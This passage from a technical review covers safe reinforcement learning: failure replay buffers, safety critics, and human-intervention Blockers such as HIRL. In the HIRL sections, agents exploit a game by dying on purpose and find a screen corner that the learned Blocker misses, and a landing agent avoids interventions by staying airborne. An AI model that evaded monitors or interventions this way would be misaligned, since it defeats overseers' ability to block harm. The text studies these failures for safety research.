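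*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm with a stronger guarantee. SABRE keeps every safety label it has received and allows an action only if every rule consistent with those labels classifies it as safe. Between episodes, it can ask an oracle, such as a human expert, about states the agent has seen.

Suppose the loading robot knows that going forward is safe up to some tile and unsafe beyond it, but not which tile. It reaches tile 6, where it has no label for "forward", so it turns back. After the episode it asks the oracle whether the move is safe. The oracle labels it safe, and the robot goes one tile further next time. When the oracle labels moving forward from tile 9 unsafe, the robot learns where the ledge is without falling.

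SABRE cannot forget, because it permanently discards any rule that contradicts an old label. For this guarantee, Bennett and colleagues assume that the oracle is always right, that the true rule is among the candidates, that the agent knows at least one policy that is always safe, and that the underlying learning algorithm provably finds near-optimal policies. A neural network trained in small steps is not guaranteed to keep fitting its old labels.

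Other theory doesn't have the agent learn from catastrophes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent learns only by asking a mentor what to do. It tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 steps, so its risk per step must shrink faster than the number of steps grows.

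The paper proves that, as the time horizon grows, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent knows the set of policies the mentor might follow, that this set is not too complex, and that the agent can apply an answer to similar situations. Some versions also assume that the inputs are not too adversarial. In general, without such conditions, an agent either needs excessive supervision or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to environments where the agent's actions have permanent effects.

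In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and instead lets the agent abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0. The agent tries an action only when the situation is familiar enough to rule out a catastrophic error. This works if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Plaut also proves that no method can work if every input is far from anything familiar. The robot on the platform fits the condition of independent draws from a fixed distribution poorly, because where it goes next depends on what it has just learned.

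## Choosing which failures to keep and how often to replay them

Learning algorithms with safety guarantees either keep every safety label permanently or don't learn from accidents at all. Most danger models are neural networks that learn from accidents in small steps, so they need another protection against forgetting, usually a failure store. The designer has to decide which experience enters the store, which is removed when it is full, and what share of each training batch comes from it. Intrinsic fear stores the last few states before each catastrophe, discards none of them, and draws half of each batch from them. Later designs differ on all three points.

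### One hundred falls under four rules

Suppose the loading robot falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again. Its memory holds 10,000 steps, and its danger model trains on batches of 32. For simplicity, each fall counts as one dangerous example. After a million steps, four common rules for keeping and replaying steps leave the model with very different data.

| Rule | Falls in memory | Falls in an average batch |
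|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0 | 0 |
| Reservoir sampling | about 1 | 0.003 |
| Keep all failures, draw evenly from the whole memory | 100 | 0.3 |
| Keep all failures, take half of each batch from them | 100 | 16 |

First in, first out is the trailing window. It has lost every fall by step 20,000.

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of everything the agent has experienced. In one version, each new step gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the memory keeps the steps with the highest numbers. If there is room for three steps and the first three numbers are 0.42, 0.91 and 0.17, a fourth step with 0.63 replaces the one with 0.17, and a fifth with 0.30 is not kept. The numbers don't depend on when a step happened, so an early step is as likely to be in the memory as a late one. With room for 10,000 steps, that chance is 1% after a million steps. If 100 of those steps were falls,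 about one stays in memory on average, and in more than a third of training runs none does.

The third rule reserves 100 places for the falls and fills the other 9,900 with recent ordinary steps. A fall then appears about once every three batches, however long the robot works without an accident. The fourth rule uses the same memory but draws half of each batch from the falls.

Reservoir sampling does badly here only because falls are rare. It works well for choosing which falls to keep. If there is room for 50 falls, and the robot falls 50 times off the end of the platform and then 50 times off the side, a first-in-first-out store keeps only the side falls, while a reservoir keeps about 25 of each.

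Even a first-in-first-out rule is much safer in a separate failure store than in an ordinary replay buffer, because only a new failure can push out an old one. A long safe period therefore doesn't empty the store.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Intrinsic fear relies on a detector to decide when a failure has happened. Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, similarly stores every state to which the environment assigns a positive cost. When this cost signal is noisy, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected total future cost exceeds a threshold. This would also store near misses, because a state can have a high expected cost even if nothing went wrong that time. But if the cost critic estimates the expected cost, a critic that has forgotten a danger will also stop new examples of it from being stored.

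Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, face the same problem with robot arms that retry a task after a failed attempt, such as a missed grasp. They look for the moves that caused the failure at the points where the estimated value dropped most. This can pick out a mistake made long before the attempt ended, which labeling only the last five steps would miss. The method works only as well as the value estimates, which they train conservatively because ordinary critics tend to overrate unfamiliar failure states.

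Their system also keeps expert demonstrations, successes and failures in three separate buffers. The critic trains on all three, but the policy trains only on demonstrations and successes, because it learns by imitation and would pick up the mistakes. Like the critic, a danger model should train on failures, since it needs them to learn to tell failures apart from everything else.

### Fixing the share of each batch

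A fixed ratio of successes to failures in replay protects whichever is scarcer, and which one is scarcer can change during training. Yuan, Stork and colleagues (2018), in *Rearrangement with Nonprehensile Manipulation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DQN to push a block across a table to a target without hitting obstacles. Most episodes fail until the robot has learned the task, and in their experience sampling uniformly from a buffer made up mostly of failures slowed learning. They argue for replaying equal shares of successful and failed episodes. Such a ratio protects the successes early in training and the failures once the agent has become careful.

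### Buffers much smaller than the agent's past

The best-known experiment on how much old experience an agent needs tested an agent's skills, not a danger model. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained one network on three tasks in simulated 3D rooms, switching between them in a repeating cycle. Half of the training data was new and half came from a replay buffer. Over 900 million frames, they compared buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames, each with reservoir sampling. The scores below are averages over all of training, so they include any drop after a change of task.

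| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| In sequence, buffer of 5 million | 30.3 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| In sequence, buffer of 50 million | 30.8 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| In sequence, buffer of 450 million | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| All three tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |

The network did nearly as well with the smallest buffer, which held about one frame in 180, as with the largest. It forgot slightly more with the smallest buffer, and Rolnick and colleagues think this may come from overfitting, because the network trained very often on the few examples stored there.

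This result is encouraging about buffer size but does not carry over directly to rare dangers. Each task made up a large share of the frames, so a random sample of any reasonable size contained plenty of all three. At the Pong agent's late rate of one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, 900 million frames would contain about 9,000 dangerous ones. The smallest buffer would hold about 50 of them and the largest about 4,500, but dangerous frames would be equally rare in batches sampled uniformly from either buffer.

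The agent kept most of its skills even when only a quarter of its data came from replay. It also remembered well with replay alone, but its score on the keys task dropped to 13.4.

Rolnick and colleagues also introduced a fourth task at different points in the cycle. An agent that trained only on replay learned the new task less well the later it appeared, because the buffer was fuller by then and the new task made up a smaller part of it. A failure store can have the same weakness. If it holds 1,000 falls off the end of the platform and 5 recent falls off the side, and supplies 16 examples per batch, a side fall turns up only about once every 13 batches. The designer can avoid this by reserving some of the 16 examples for recent failures, much as Rolnick and colleagues' standard method always mixes in new experience.

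Their buffer also stored the network's prediction for each frame at the time the frame was recorded. During replay, a penalty discouraged the network from drifting from those old predictions. Without the penalty, the scores were 28.7, 7.8 and 16.6, still far better than with no replay. A danger model could also store its earlier rating with each failure. This would preserve the difference between mild and certain danger, which a label of 0 or 1 loses, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the old ratings.

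### Skipping experience that the current policy would not produce

Some replay methods deliberately ignore old experience. Novati and Koumoutsakos (2019), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, point out that an agent's updates can become inaccurate when its stored experience comes from a policy very unlike its current one. Their method, ReF-ER, compares how likely each stored action is under the current policy $\pi$ with how likely it was under the policy $\mu$ that took it:

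$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

If $\rho$ lies between $1/c$ and $c$, the agent learns from the experience as usual. Otherwise the experience contributes nothing to the ordinary update. The cut-off $c$ starts at 5 and shrinks towards 1 during training, reaching 3 after 2 million steps and about 1.7 after 10 million. A second rule adds a penalty that pulls the current policy towards the policies that generated the stored experience. The penalty's strength adjusts automatically so that only about a tenth of the buffer falls outside the limits.

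At the time of an old fall, the robot's policy stepped forward from tile 9 half the time. It now does so once in 100 visits, so the ratio is 0.02. This is far below the initial limit of 0.2, so ReF-ER skips the fall. The better the robot learns from an experience, the sooner ReF-ER starts skipping it. The second rule makes this slightly worse because it also applies to skipped experience. The old fall no longer teaches the agent to avoid stepping forward, but it still pulls the policy towards its old version, which stepped forward more often.

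Novati and Koumoutsakos did not test this effect. Their design made sense for the simulated robots they used, which control their joints continuously. Old actions can be so far from current ones in these tasks that learning from them distorts the value estimates. ReF-ER consistently improved on ordinary replay in these tests. Prioritised replay, which would tend to replay a surprising fall more often, generally did worse than ordinary replay when they combined it with DDPG, a standard method.

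One of their tasks did have a boundary to avoid. A small body had to stay in the wake of a moving cylinder, and leaving the permitted area lost the agent 100 points and ended the run. Of the methods tested, DDPG with ReF-ER learned fastest to stay inside. Skipping unlikely experience therefore doesn't stop an agent from learning to avoid a danger in the first place. The comparison used three runs of each method. It reported returns, so it doesn't show whether the agents later began to cross the boundary again.

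De Bruin, Kober and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion on a robot control problem in an earlier paper, *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They found that training can fail when the stored experience covers too narrow a range, and they stressed the value of negative experience far from the best policy. Novati and Koumoutsakos describe the 2015 method as the opposite of theirs. They did not compare the two because de Bruin and colleagues had called their own method unsuitable when the policy changes over many iterations.

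The two positions are easier to reconcile for a danger model than for an agent. The choice depends on which facts in an old record still hold. "Stepping forward from tile 9 led to a fall" is true whatever the robot's current policy, so there is no reason to skip it. "The robot fell within five steps of reaching tile 7" depended on what the robot did during those steps, so training on it may make the model less accurate for a more skilful robot.

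### Two buffers for a walking robot

The safety critic for the simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged walking robot, has the most explicit protection against forgetting among the recent designs. It learns from separate buffers of safe and unsafe experience, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* gives the risk of forgetting as a reason for keeping them apart. Each training batch takes 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one.

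The robot walked more reliably with this critic and its shield than with PPO alone or with an older kind of learned safety filter, both under random action errors and under sudden pushes. Of the prediction horizons tested (1, 10, 25 and 50 steps), 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise between safety and speed. The robot handled pushes better with a critic that rates the action together with the state than with one that rates only the state.

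No experiment removed the unsafe buffer or changed its share, so the claim that it prevents forgetting is supported only by reasoning. The paper also doesn't state the buffer's size or a rule for discarding entries. The training setup weakens the loop that the buffer should protect against, because the simulator gives the robot random pushes, delayed commands and faulty joint signals, which can knock over even a skilled walker. The robot may therefore have kept falling throughout training, in which case a single buffer might have worked too.

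The closest thing to a direct test of the critic compares it with a fall predictor in the style of SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. The designers pushed the robot at random and measured how often each predictor was wrong in the last five steps of an episode.

| Measure | New critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | New critic, rough ground | SafeFall, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
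| Unsafe episodes called safe | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Safe episodes called unsafe | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Warning before a fall, in steps | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The new critic misses fewer falls and warns earlier, but it raises several times as many false alarms. The two predictors differ in their labels and in how they combine networks, so the difference in performance can't be attributed to the unsafe buffer.

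The percentages also need caution because at least one of them cannot match its definition. A predictor that is wrong on 8% of unsafe episodes and 7% of safe ones must be right on 92% to 93% of all episodes, whatever the mix, but the paper reports an accuracy of 62%.

### Keeping only the latest unsafe states

MICE does nearly the opposite, storing only the previous policy's unsafe states in its memory. It is also meant to correct a problem other than forgetting.

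An agent that has exceeded its cost limit looks for the actions with the lowest estimated costs. The critic's estimates are noisy, so the lowest ones tend to be too low, and dangerous places look safer than they are. Q-learning overestimates rewards in a similar way, by choosing the actions with the highest estimates. Underestimating costs this way can happen even with plentiful data, whereas forgetting requires the dangerous data to run out. A critic whose estimates are too low may have either problem or both.

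Gao and colleagues tried the familiar remedy of training two cost critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attributed to the two networks remaining correlated. MICE instead adds an extra cost to states that resemble those in its memory. This cost depends on the 10 most similar stored states and grows with the number of close matches, so a place where the agent had ten accidents gets a higher extra cost than a place where it had one. Before normalisation, the extra cost is about 3.2 if all ten match exactly, 1 if one matches and the rest are far away, and 0.1 if all ten are at distance 1.

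A balancing factor sets the weight of the extra cost. It rises when the critic underestimates the cost the agent incurs and falls when the critic overestimates it. It also fades with every update. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gao and colleagues use, the fading alone would cut the weight to about an eighth after 20 updates and to almost nothing after 50, so the weight would stay up only if the critic kept underestimating the cost.

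Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks with obstacles or boundaries and on four running tasks with a speed limit. They ran each method six times, for 10 million steps each. The agents had to keep their total cost per episode below 25, and in the running tasks MICE did so throughout.

Another MICE experiment replaced the extra cost with a fixed amount of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. So MICE does not work simply by raising every cost estimate. None of the comparisons used a permanent memory, so they don't show whether a memory of recent unsafe states is better than a permanent one.

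### After an iteration without accidents

An iteration without accidents should leave MICE's memory empty, but Gao and colleagues do not say whether it does or whether MICE keeps the most recent unsafe states.

The question matters less in most of their experiments because an agent can respect a cost limit of 25 and still enter hazards. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, the agent may spend up to 25 steps of every episode there, and those steps refill the memory. The memory is most likely to run out of failures when the limit is zero, which is also when an accident matters most. Gao and colleagues tried a limit of zero on one navigation task and report that the agent complied, but they do not report what the memory contained.

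An empty memory would also remove the method's theoretical advantage. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected cost of each new policy is at most the cost limit, minus the total extra cost expected under that policy, plus the same policy-change term as in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound. With an empty memory, the extra cost is zero and the bound is the same as that of CPO, the older method on which one version of MICE builds. With Gao and colleagues' settings, the policy-change term adds 28 to a limit of 25 if the new policy changes the expected cost by as much as 0.02 in any state.

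The method's other defence is its limit on policy change. Gao and colleagues set this limit to 0.01, which means the probabilities of the agent's actions can shift by at most about 7 percentage points on average in one update. That prevents a sudden return to an old danger, but ten updates in the same direction can add up to 70 points. If the robot spends 50 updates in the middle of the platform and then drifts back to the ledge, the memory will hold nothing about the ledge until the robot falls again.

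Gao and colleagues claim that the memory helps against catastrophic forgetting and prevents repeated encounters with the same hazards. They make this claim alongside the comparison with the two-critic remedy, but that comparison measured estimation errors, rewards and costs, not whether an agent remembered a hazard it had stopped visiting. A simple change would make the claim more plausible. MICE could replace the stored states only when new unsafe ones arrive, although it would then sometimes use states from a policy that has since changed a great deal.

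### Failures from other agents and from records

A store can also hold failures that the current agent never had. Gao and colleagues suggest filling MICE's memory from an existing dataset in areas such as driving, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive. They would then resample the data to correct for differences between the recorded behaviour and the agent's own.

In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues had already used recorded violations to train a risk estimate before the agent started learning its task. When the estimated risk of an action is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. With the recordings, the agent can avoid some of the accidents that intrinsic fear needs before it can learn anything.

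Recorded violations protect against forgetting only if the model trains on them often enough. Suppose a designer starts a buffer with 5,000 violations and the agent then adds a million safe steps. If training samples the buffer uniformly, violations make up about 0.5% of the data, and their share keeps falling as the agent adds more safe steps. Storing violations in a separate buffer lets the designer set their share of the training data and keep it constant.

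A third source is the agent's own past, when it failed more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues wanted to find the situations in which a trained agent fails and estimate how often it does. Their agents failed so rarely that random testing could miss the failures entirely, so they trained a failure predictor on less robust versions of the agent, partly with data left over from training, and used it to choose the test situations. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures and estimated their frequency orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

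Their predictor learned from weaker agents, so it overestimated how often the final agent would fail. This did little harm because the predictor only had to rank situations by danger, and the test runs then measured the true failure rate. In a danger model that penalises or blocks actions, the same overestimate would stop the stronger agent from doing things it could do safely. Both uses also depend on weak and strong agents failing in similar situations. A fast robot may skid off the platform at a speed its slower predecessors never reached, so the records of their falls would not include this kind of failure.

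### The costs of replaying failures

The first drawback is overfitting. In the 100-fall example, half of every batch comes from the falls, so a model that trains on one batch per step sees each fall about 160,000 times in a million steps, compared with about 32 times for an ordinary step in a trailing window. The network can learn to recognise the particular images, down to a scratch on the floor, and miss a fall that starts from a slightly different angle. Taking one stored fall per batch instead of 16 cuts the count to 10,000 per fall. The walking robot's critic also uses a penalty that discourages abrupt changes in its ratings, which should help, though the experiments do not test it separately.

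Filling a large share of each batch with failures also makes the model overcautious, as happened with tile 8 under intrinsic fear's half-and-half batches. Suppose one in 100 states the robot visits is dangerous, and a sensor reading is 10 times as common in dangerous states as in safe ones. Bayes' rule gives the danger rating a well-fitted model would assign to that reading for each share of dangerous examples in its batches.

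| Share of dangerous examples in each batch | Rating of the reading |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the true share) | 9% |
| 1 in 32 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 91% |
| 4 in 5 | 98% |

The last row uses the walking robot's ratio. At that ratio, the critic's ratings are far above the true frequency of falls, even though the robot's designers expect the unsafe buffer to help keep them calibrated. The critic gives less weight to distant falls, which offsets part of the excess, and the buffer may well keep the ratings steady over training. Such ratios may have contributed to the critic's false alarms, although its deliberate reliance on the more pessimistic of its five networks would have the same effect.

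Rescaling the ratings requires an estimate of how common danger is. This rate changes with the policy, and the estimate should not come from the current careful policy alone, because a policy that has drifted back towards the ledge will encounter danger far more often. Where false alarms do little harm, accepting some overcaution may be simpler.

MICE discards old states because their labels go stale, and a permanent store will keep those stale labels. The designer can correct some of them if the store records the state, the action and what happened next at every step, as well as the label. When the robot becomes more skilful, the designer can then shorten the fear radius and relabel the old episodes, which would not be possible with labels alone.

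Storage matters least, even for camera images. The block-pushing robot's colour images are 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers each. At one byte per number, 100,000 such failures take up about 4.9 gigabytes. Searching the store can be a bigger burden than holding it. MICE compares every training example with every stored state, so its computing time grows in proportion to the size of the memory. Compressing the states first reduces the work without a measurable loss of safety. A designer with more failures than fit can use reservoir sampling within the store to keep a random subset, since half of 100,000 falls is still 50,000.

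## Human interventions turned into a catastrophe classifier

A failure store can hold only failures that have already happened to this agent or another one. A human overseer can supply examples of danger without any failures by stopping dangerous actions before they take effect. Saunders and colleagues used this idea in a 2017 training scheme called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). A person watches the agent for a few hours, and then a classifier called the Blocker takes over.

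### How the scheme works

The overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe. In HIRL, a catastrophic action is one that the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even from a beginner. A car that is learning may drive too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Training then has three phases:

1. A person watches a new agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it.
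2. The researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, a neural network that classifies images, on these labels.
3. The Blocker replaces the person for good, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

If the loading robot proposes to step forward from tile 9 and the overseer sends "back" instead, the record contains "forward at tile 9, blocked", although the robot has not fallen. Because the label describes the proposed action rather than what happened afterwards, the rescue adds an example of danger to the data, whereas a rescue could add an example of safety to the data for the walking robot's critic.

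The Blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to miss almost no catastrophic actions, so they suggested starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the game. Suppose 60 of 10,000 recorded actions are catastrophic. A threshold of 0.5 might miss 3 of them and block 20 safe actions, while a threshold of 0.05 might miss none and block 500 safe ones. The lower threshold is better as long as the agent can still learn with 5% of its safe actions blocked.

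No threshold can guarantee that a Blocker will catch every later catastrophe. If it catches all 120 catastrophes in a set it did not train on, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that later catastrophes resemble the recorded ones.

### Results on three games

Saunders and colleagues picked one catastrophe for each of three Atari games, choosing ones that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, it only has to move the paddle up. They left out outcomes such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

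| Game | Catastrophe | Agent with no oversight | Agent with HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The Road Runner agent still died about once every 10,000 frames, or about 1,000 times per ten million frames. Agents with blocking improved faster than agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the catastrophic action.

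HIRL does not stop the agent from forgetting. In the Pong learning-rate test, the agent still proposed about one catastrophic action per 100,000 frames after it had mastered the game. At that rate, the Blocker has to catch about 100 attempts in every ten million frames. The Blocker makes the agent's forgetting harmless, but only while the Blocker stays in place.

In Space Invaders, the agent's caution stopped it from producing new examples while the human was still overseeing it. After the human blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the middle or right barrier. Saunders and colleagues estimate that the human would have needed about 70 hours to collect examples under those two barriers. They instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right,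 and labelling took about 4 hours.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a more extreme reaction. An agent was trained to land using RLIF, an existing method that treats each intervention as a negative reward. It avoided interventions by staying in the air, so an overseer watching it would have learned nothing about dangerous landings.

### The Road Runner failure

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird, which scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. Learning agents tend to exploit the game by having the bird die at exactly the right moment, so that it repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. An agent that scores more by dying will keep using any way of dying that the Blocker doesn't prevent.

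An early Blocker kept deaths rare, apart from a few short spikes, for 16 million frames. The agent then found a new version of the exploit, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the coyote. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues believe the Blocker missed these deaths because the top of the screen looks unlike the places in its training examples.

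The Blocker failed because it had never learned to recognise a death in that corner, not because it had forgotten. Its weights had not changed since the human left.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The success of this repair complicates the explanation, because correcting labels adds no new frames. If the data had no corner deaths before, they had none afterwards. The wrong labels may have taught the Blocker that some ordinary deaths were safe, and without them it may have generalised better to the corner. Or the gap may have remained, and the agent did not happen to find it again. Either way, a frozen Blocker keeps making the errors it learned from wrong labels for as long as it is in use.

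### The same Blocker with other agents

A Blocker trained on one agent's proposals can also oversee other agents, so the human doesn't have to label again for each new design. Saunders and colleagues applied the Pong Blocker to A3C agents with different networks and settings, and to a Double DQN. It blocked every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

They also tested the Blocker on an A3C agent they had previously trained in a modified Pong that rewarded entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped this agent every time. This test matters most for forgetting because the agent resembles a policy that has returned to a danger it used to avoid. The Pong Blocker's examples came from a beginner that often tried to enter the zone, not from a careful agent.

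Pong is an easy case, however, because the paddle's position determines whether an action is catastrophic. The Blocker that learned this had only two small convolutional layers and two hidden layers of ten units each. In Road Runner, where deaths are more varied, the agent, without any special training, found catastrophic actions that the Blocker failed to block.

### Frozen and retrained Blockers

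In a 2018 summary of the work, Saunders and colleagues explain that their approach avoids the agent's forgetting problem because the Blocker stays fixed while the agent keeps learning. But a fixed Blocker also cannot learn new dangers. If the loading robot becomes fast enough to skid off the side of the platform, the Blocker still has to rely on its first few hours of examples.

A lookup table would avoid this dilemma. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an earlier paper that HIRL builds on, describes a table that stores each blocked pair of state and action so that a program can repeat the human's decision. But the paper notes that with infinitely many catastrophic actions, the program must generalise from the stored ones. A neural network can generalise, but it can also forget what it has learned.

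Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further oversight phases as the agent's behaviour shifts, but by then the agent hardly ever proposes anything dangerous. If it made one catastrophic proposal per 100,000 observations, a second phase as long as the one in Pong, about 20,000 observations, would contain 0.2 such proposals on average, and about four in five of these phases would contain none. A Blocker retrained only on labels from a phase with none could learn to allow everything and still be right about all its training data.

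The same thing can happen when the second phase is full of a new kind of danger. Suppose the human had returned to Road Runner just after the agent discovered the corner. At 0.002 deaths per frame, 20,000 frames would contain about 40 deaths, nearly all in the corner. A Blocker retrained only on those frames could learn about the corner but forget ordinary collisions with the coyote, and the agent could go back to its old exploit.

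The new labels therefore have to be added to the old ones, so that the Blocker trains on corner deaths and ordinary collisions together and learning about one doesn't overwrite what it learned about the other. The old labels also stay correct as the agent improves.

The share of blocked actions in the training set would still shrink. After ten phases like the one in Pong, nine of them with a careful agent, the set would hold about 122 catastrophes in 200,000 observations, or one in 1,600. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave the blocked and allowed examples equal total weight, which would also keep the shrinking share from lowering the Blocker's scores.

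The Blocker's own decisions cannot replace human labels, because if it trained on them after the human left, every catastrophe it missed would be labeled as safe.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's working time with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

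$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that avoided the zone from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6 \text{ million seconds} \approx 110 \text{ days}$$

of watching around the clock, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. The human spends a little over 2 minutes per example while the agent is clumsy and about 22 hours per example once it is careful. Anyone who hopes to refresh a Blocker's memory by waiting for a careful agent to slip pays the higher price.

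The period when the agent often proposes catastrophes, so that examples take little human time to collect, also ends early. Even if the agent had kept up its early rate for all 200,000 frames, it would have proposed only about 1,200 catastrophes. That is ten times as many as it took to train the Pong Blocker, but training a Blocker for a more varied danger might take more.

Some dangers are also hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would need at least a year to watch all those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

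A Blocker still saves a great deal of work compared with a permanent human overseer. According to the 2018 summary, watching all 5 million frames of Space Invaders training would take 125 hours, compared with the 4 hours the human spent. At the human's labelling rate of about 10,000 frames an hour, it would take 500 hours. The lower figure is right if the human has to judge only every fourth frame, which is how often this agent chose an action.

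### Finding danger sooner

Most of the remedies Saunders and colleagues propose lower one factor in the formula. For instance, a Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers $N_{\text{cat}}$. An agent that learns faster may not help, because it also learns to avoid catastrophes sooner, which raises $\rho$.

One proposal is to use agents that seek out catastrophes early. If an agent proposed a catastrophe in one of every 10 observations, the human could collect 120 examples in 16 minutes. Xu and colleagues did something similar in simulated tasks with obstacles. They withheld the penalty for hitting the obstacle while the human was watching, so the agent did not quickly learn to stay away, and they started some episodes close to the obstacle. Oversight took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a four-legged walker, enough time for about 108,000 and 180,000 labels at about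 0.1 seconds each.

A catastrophe-seeking agent could also help with retraining. The human could oversee it in short sessions and add the results to the old labels while the careful agent kept working. This is safe only if the human can block every catastrophic action in time, or if the sessions run in a simulator.

### Calling the human back

Another proposal is to call the human only when needed. If the robot spends one observation in 100 near the ledge, a human who watches only those moments could collect the 120 late examples in about a day instead of 110 days. But this requires detecting when the robot is near the ledge, and a learned detector is itself a danger model. Saunders and colleagues note that the detector must have no false negatives for new kinds of catastrophe. If it kept retraining on a careful agent's data, it could forget the ledge and stop calling the human.

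A detector of unfamiliar states fails more safely. If it compares each state with a store of past states and the store loses old entries, a ledge the robot has not visited for a long time will look new again, and the detector will call the human unnecessarily. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a related rule: the agent acts alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about.

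In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders acknowledged that a full handover to the Blocker may not be possible in many domains. If the agent meets some situations only late in training, the human must either watch the whole time or come back when those situations are detected.

### Learning a model of the environment

An agent that learns to predict the results of its actions can reject a dangerous one without trying it. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used such a model to choose the agent's actions while a human blocked the unsafe ones, for up to 1,000 steps. They compared the Blocker that learned from these interventions with one that learned from an ordinary trial-and-error agent. The task was to cross a small island without stepping into the water. Recall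 is the share of bad actions that the Blocker catches, and precision is the share of its blocks that are justified.

| Labelled steps | Recall, model-based data | Recall, ordinary data | Precision, model-based data | Precision, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 69% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 81% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

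Prakash and colleagues report that the model-based Blocker had the higher average recall, but by their figures it averaged 98% and the other Blocker averaged 98.5%. The model-based Blocker did raise fewer false alarms.

The Blocker trained on 1,000 model-based steps had perfect recall on the test examples, but the agent still entered the water 22 times during training. An ordinary agent entered it 188 times without a Blocker and 157 times with one. The 22 entries suggest that the test examples did not cover everything the agent went on to do.

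In one of the tasks Xu and colleagues used, a puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step and can slow down by only 0.002 per step. It needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed, so a Blocker that reacts just before a collision acts too late. Their system uses a learned model to predict where the current policy will take the puck over several steps, and a group of Blockers rates the danger of each predicted state. If the danger is too high, a planner takes over. The system had almost no catastrophes in the puck tasks, whereas a version of HIRL without the look-ahead prevented only those that could still be avoided at the last moment.

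This division of work also keeps the labels stable. The human labels only contact with the obstacle, which is a catastrophe however skilful the agent is, and the model predicts which earlier states lead to contact. But Xu and colleagues' model of the puck's movement keeps training on the agent's experience, so it could become inaccurate near obstacles that the agent no longer approaches.

### Robots that learn from their overseers

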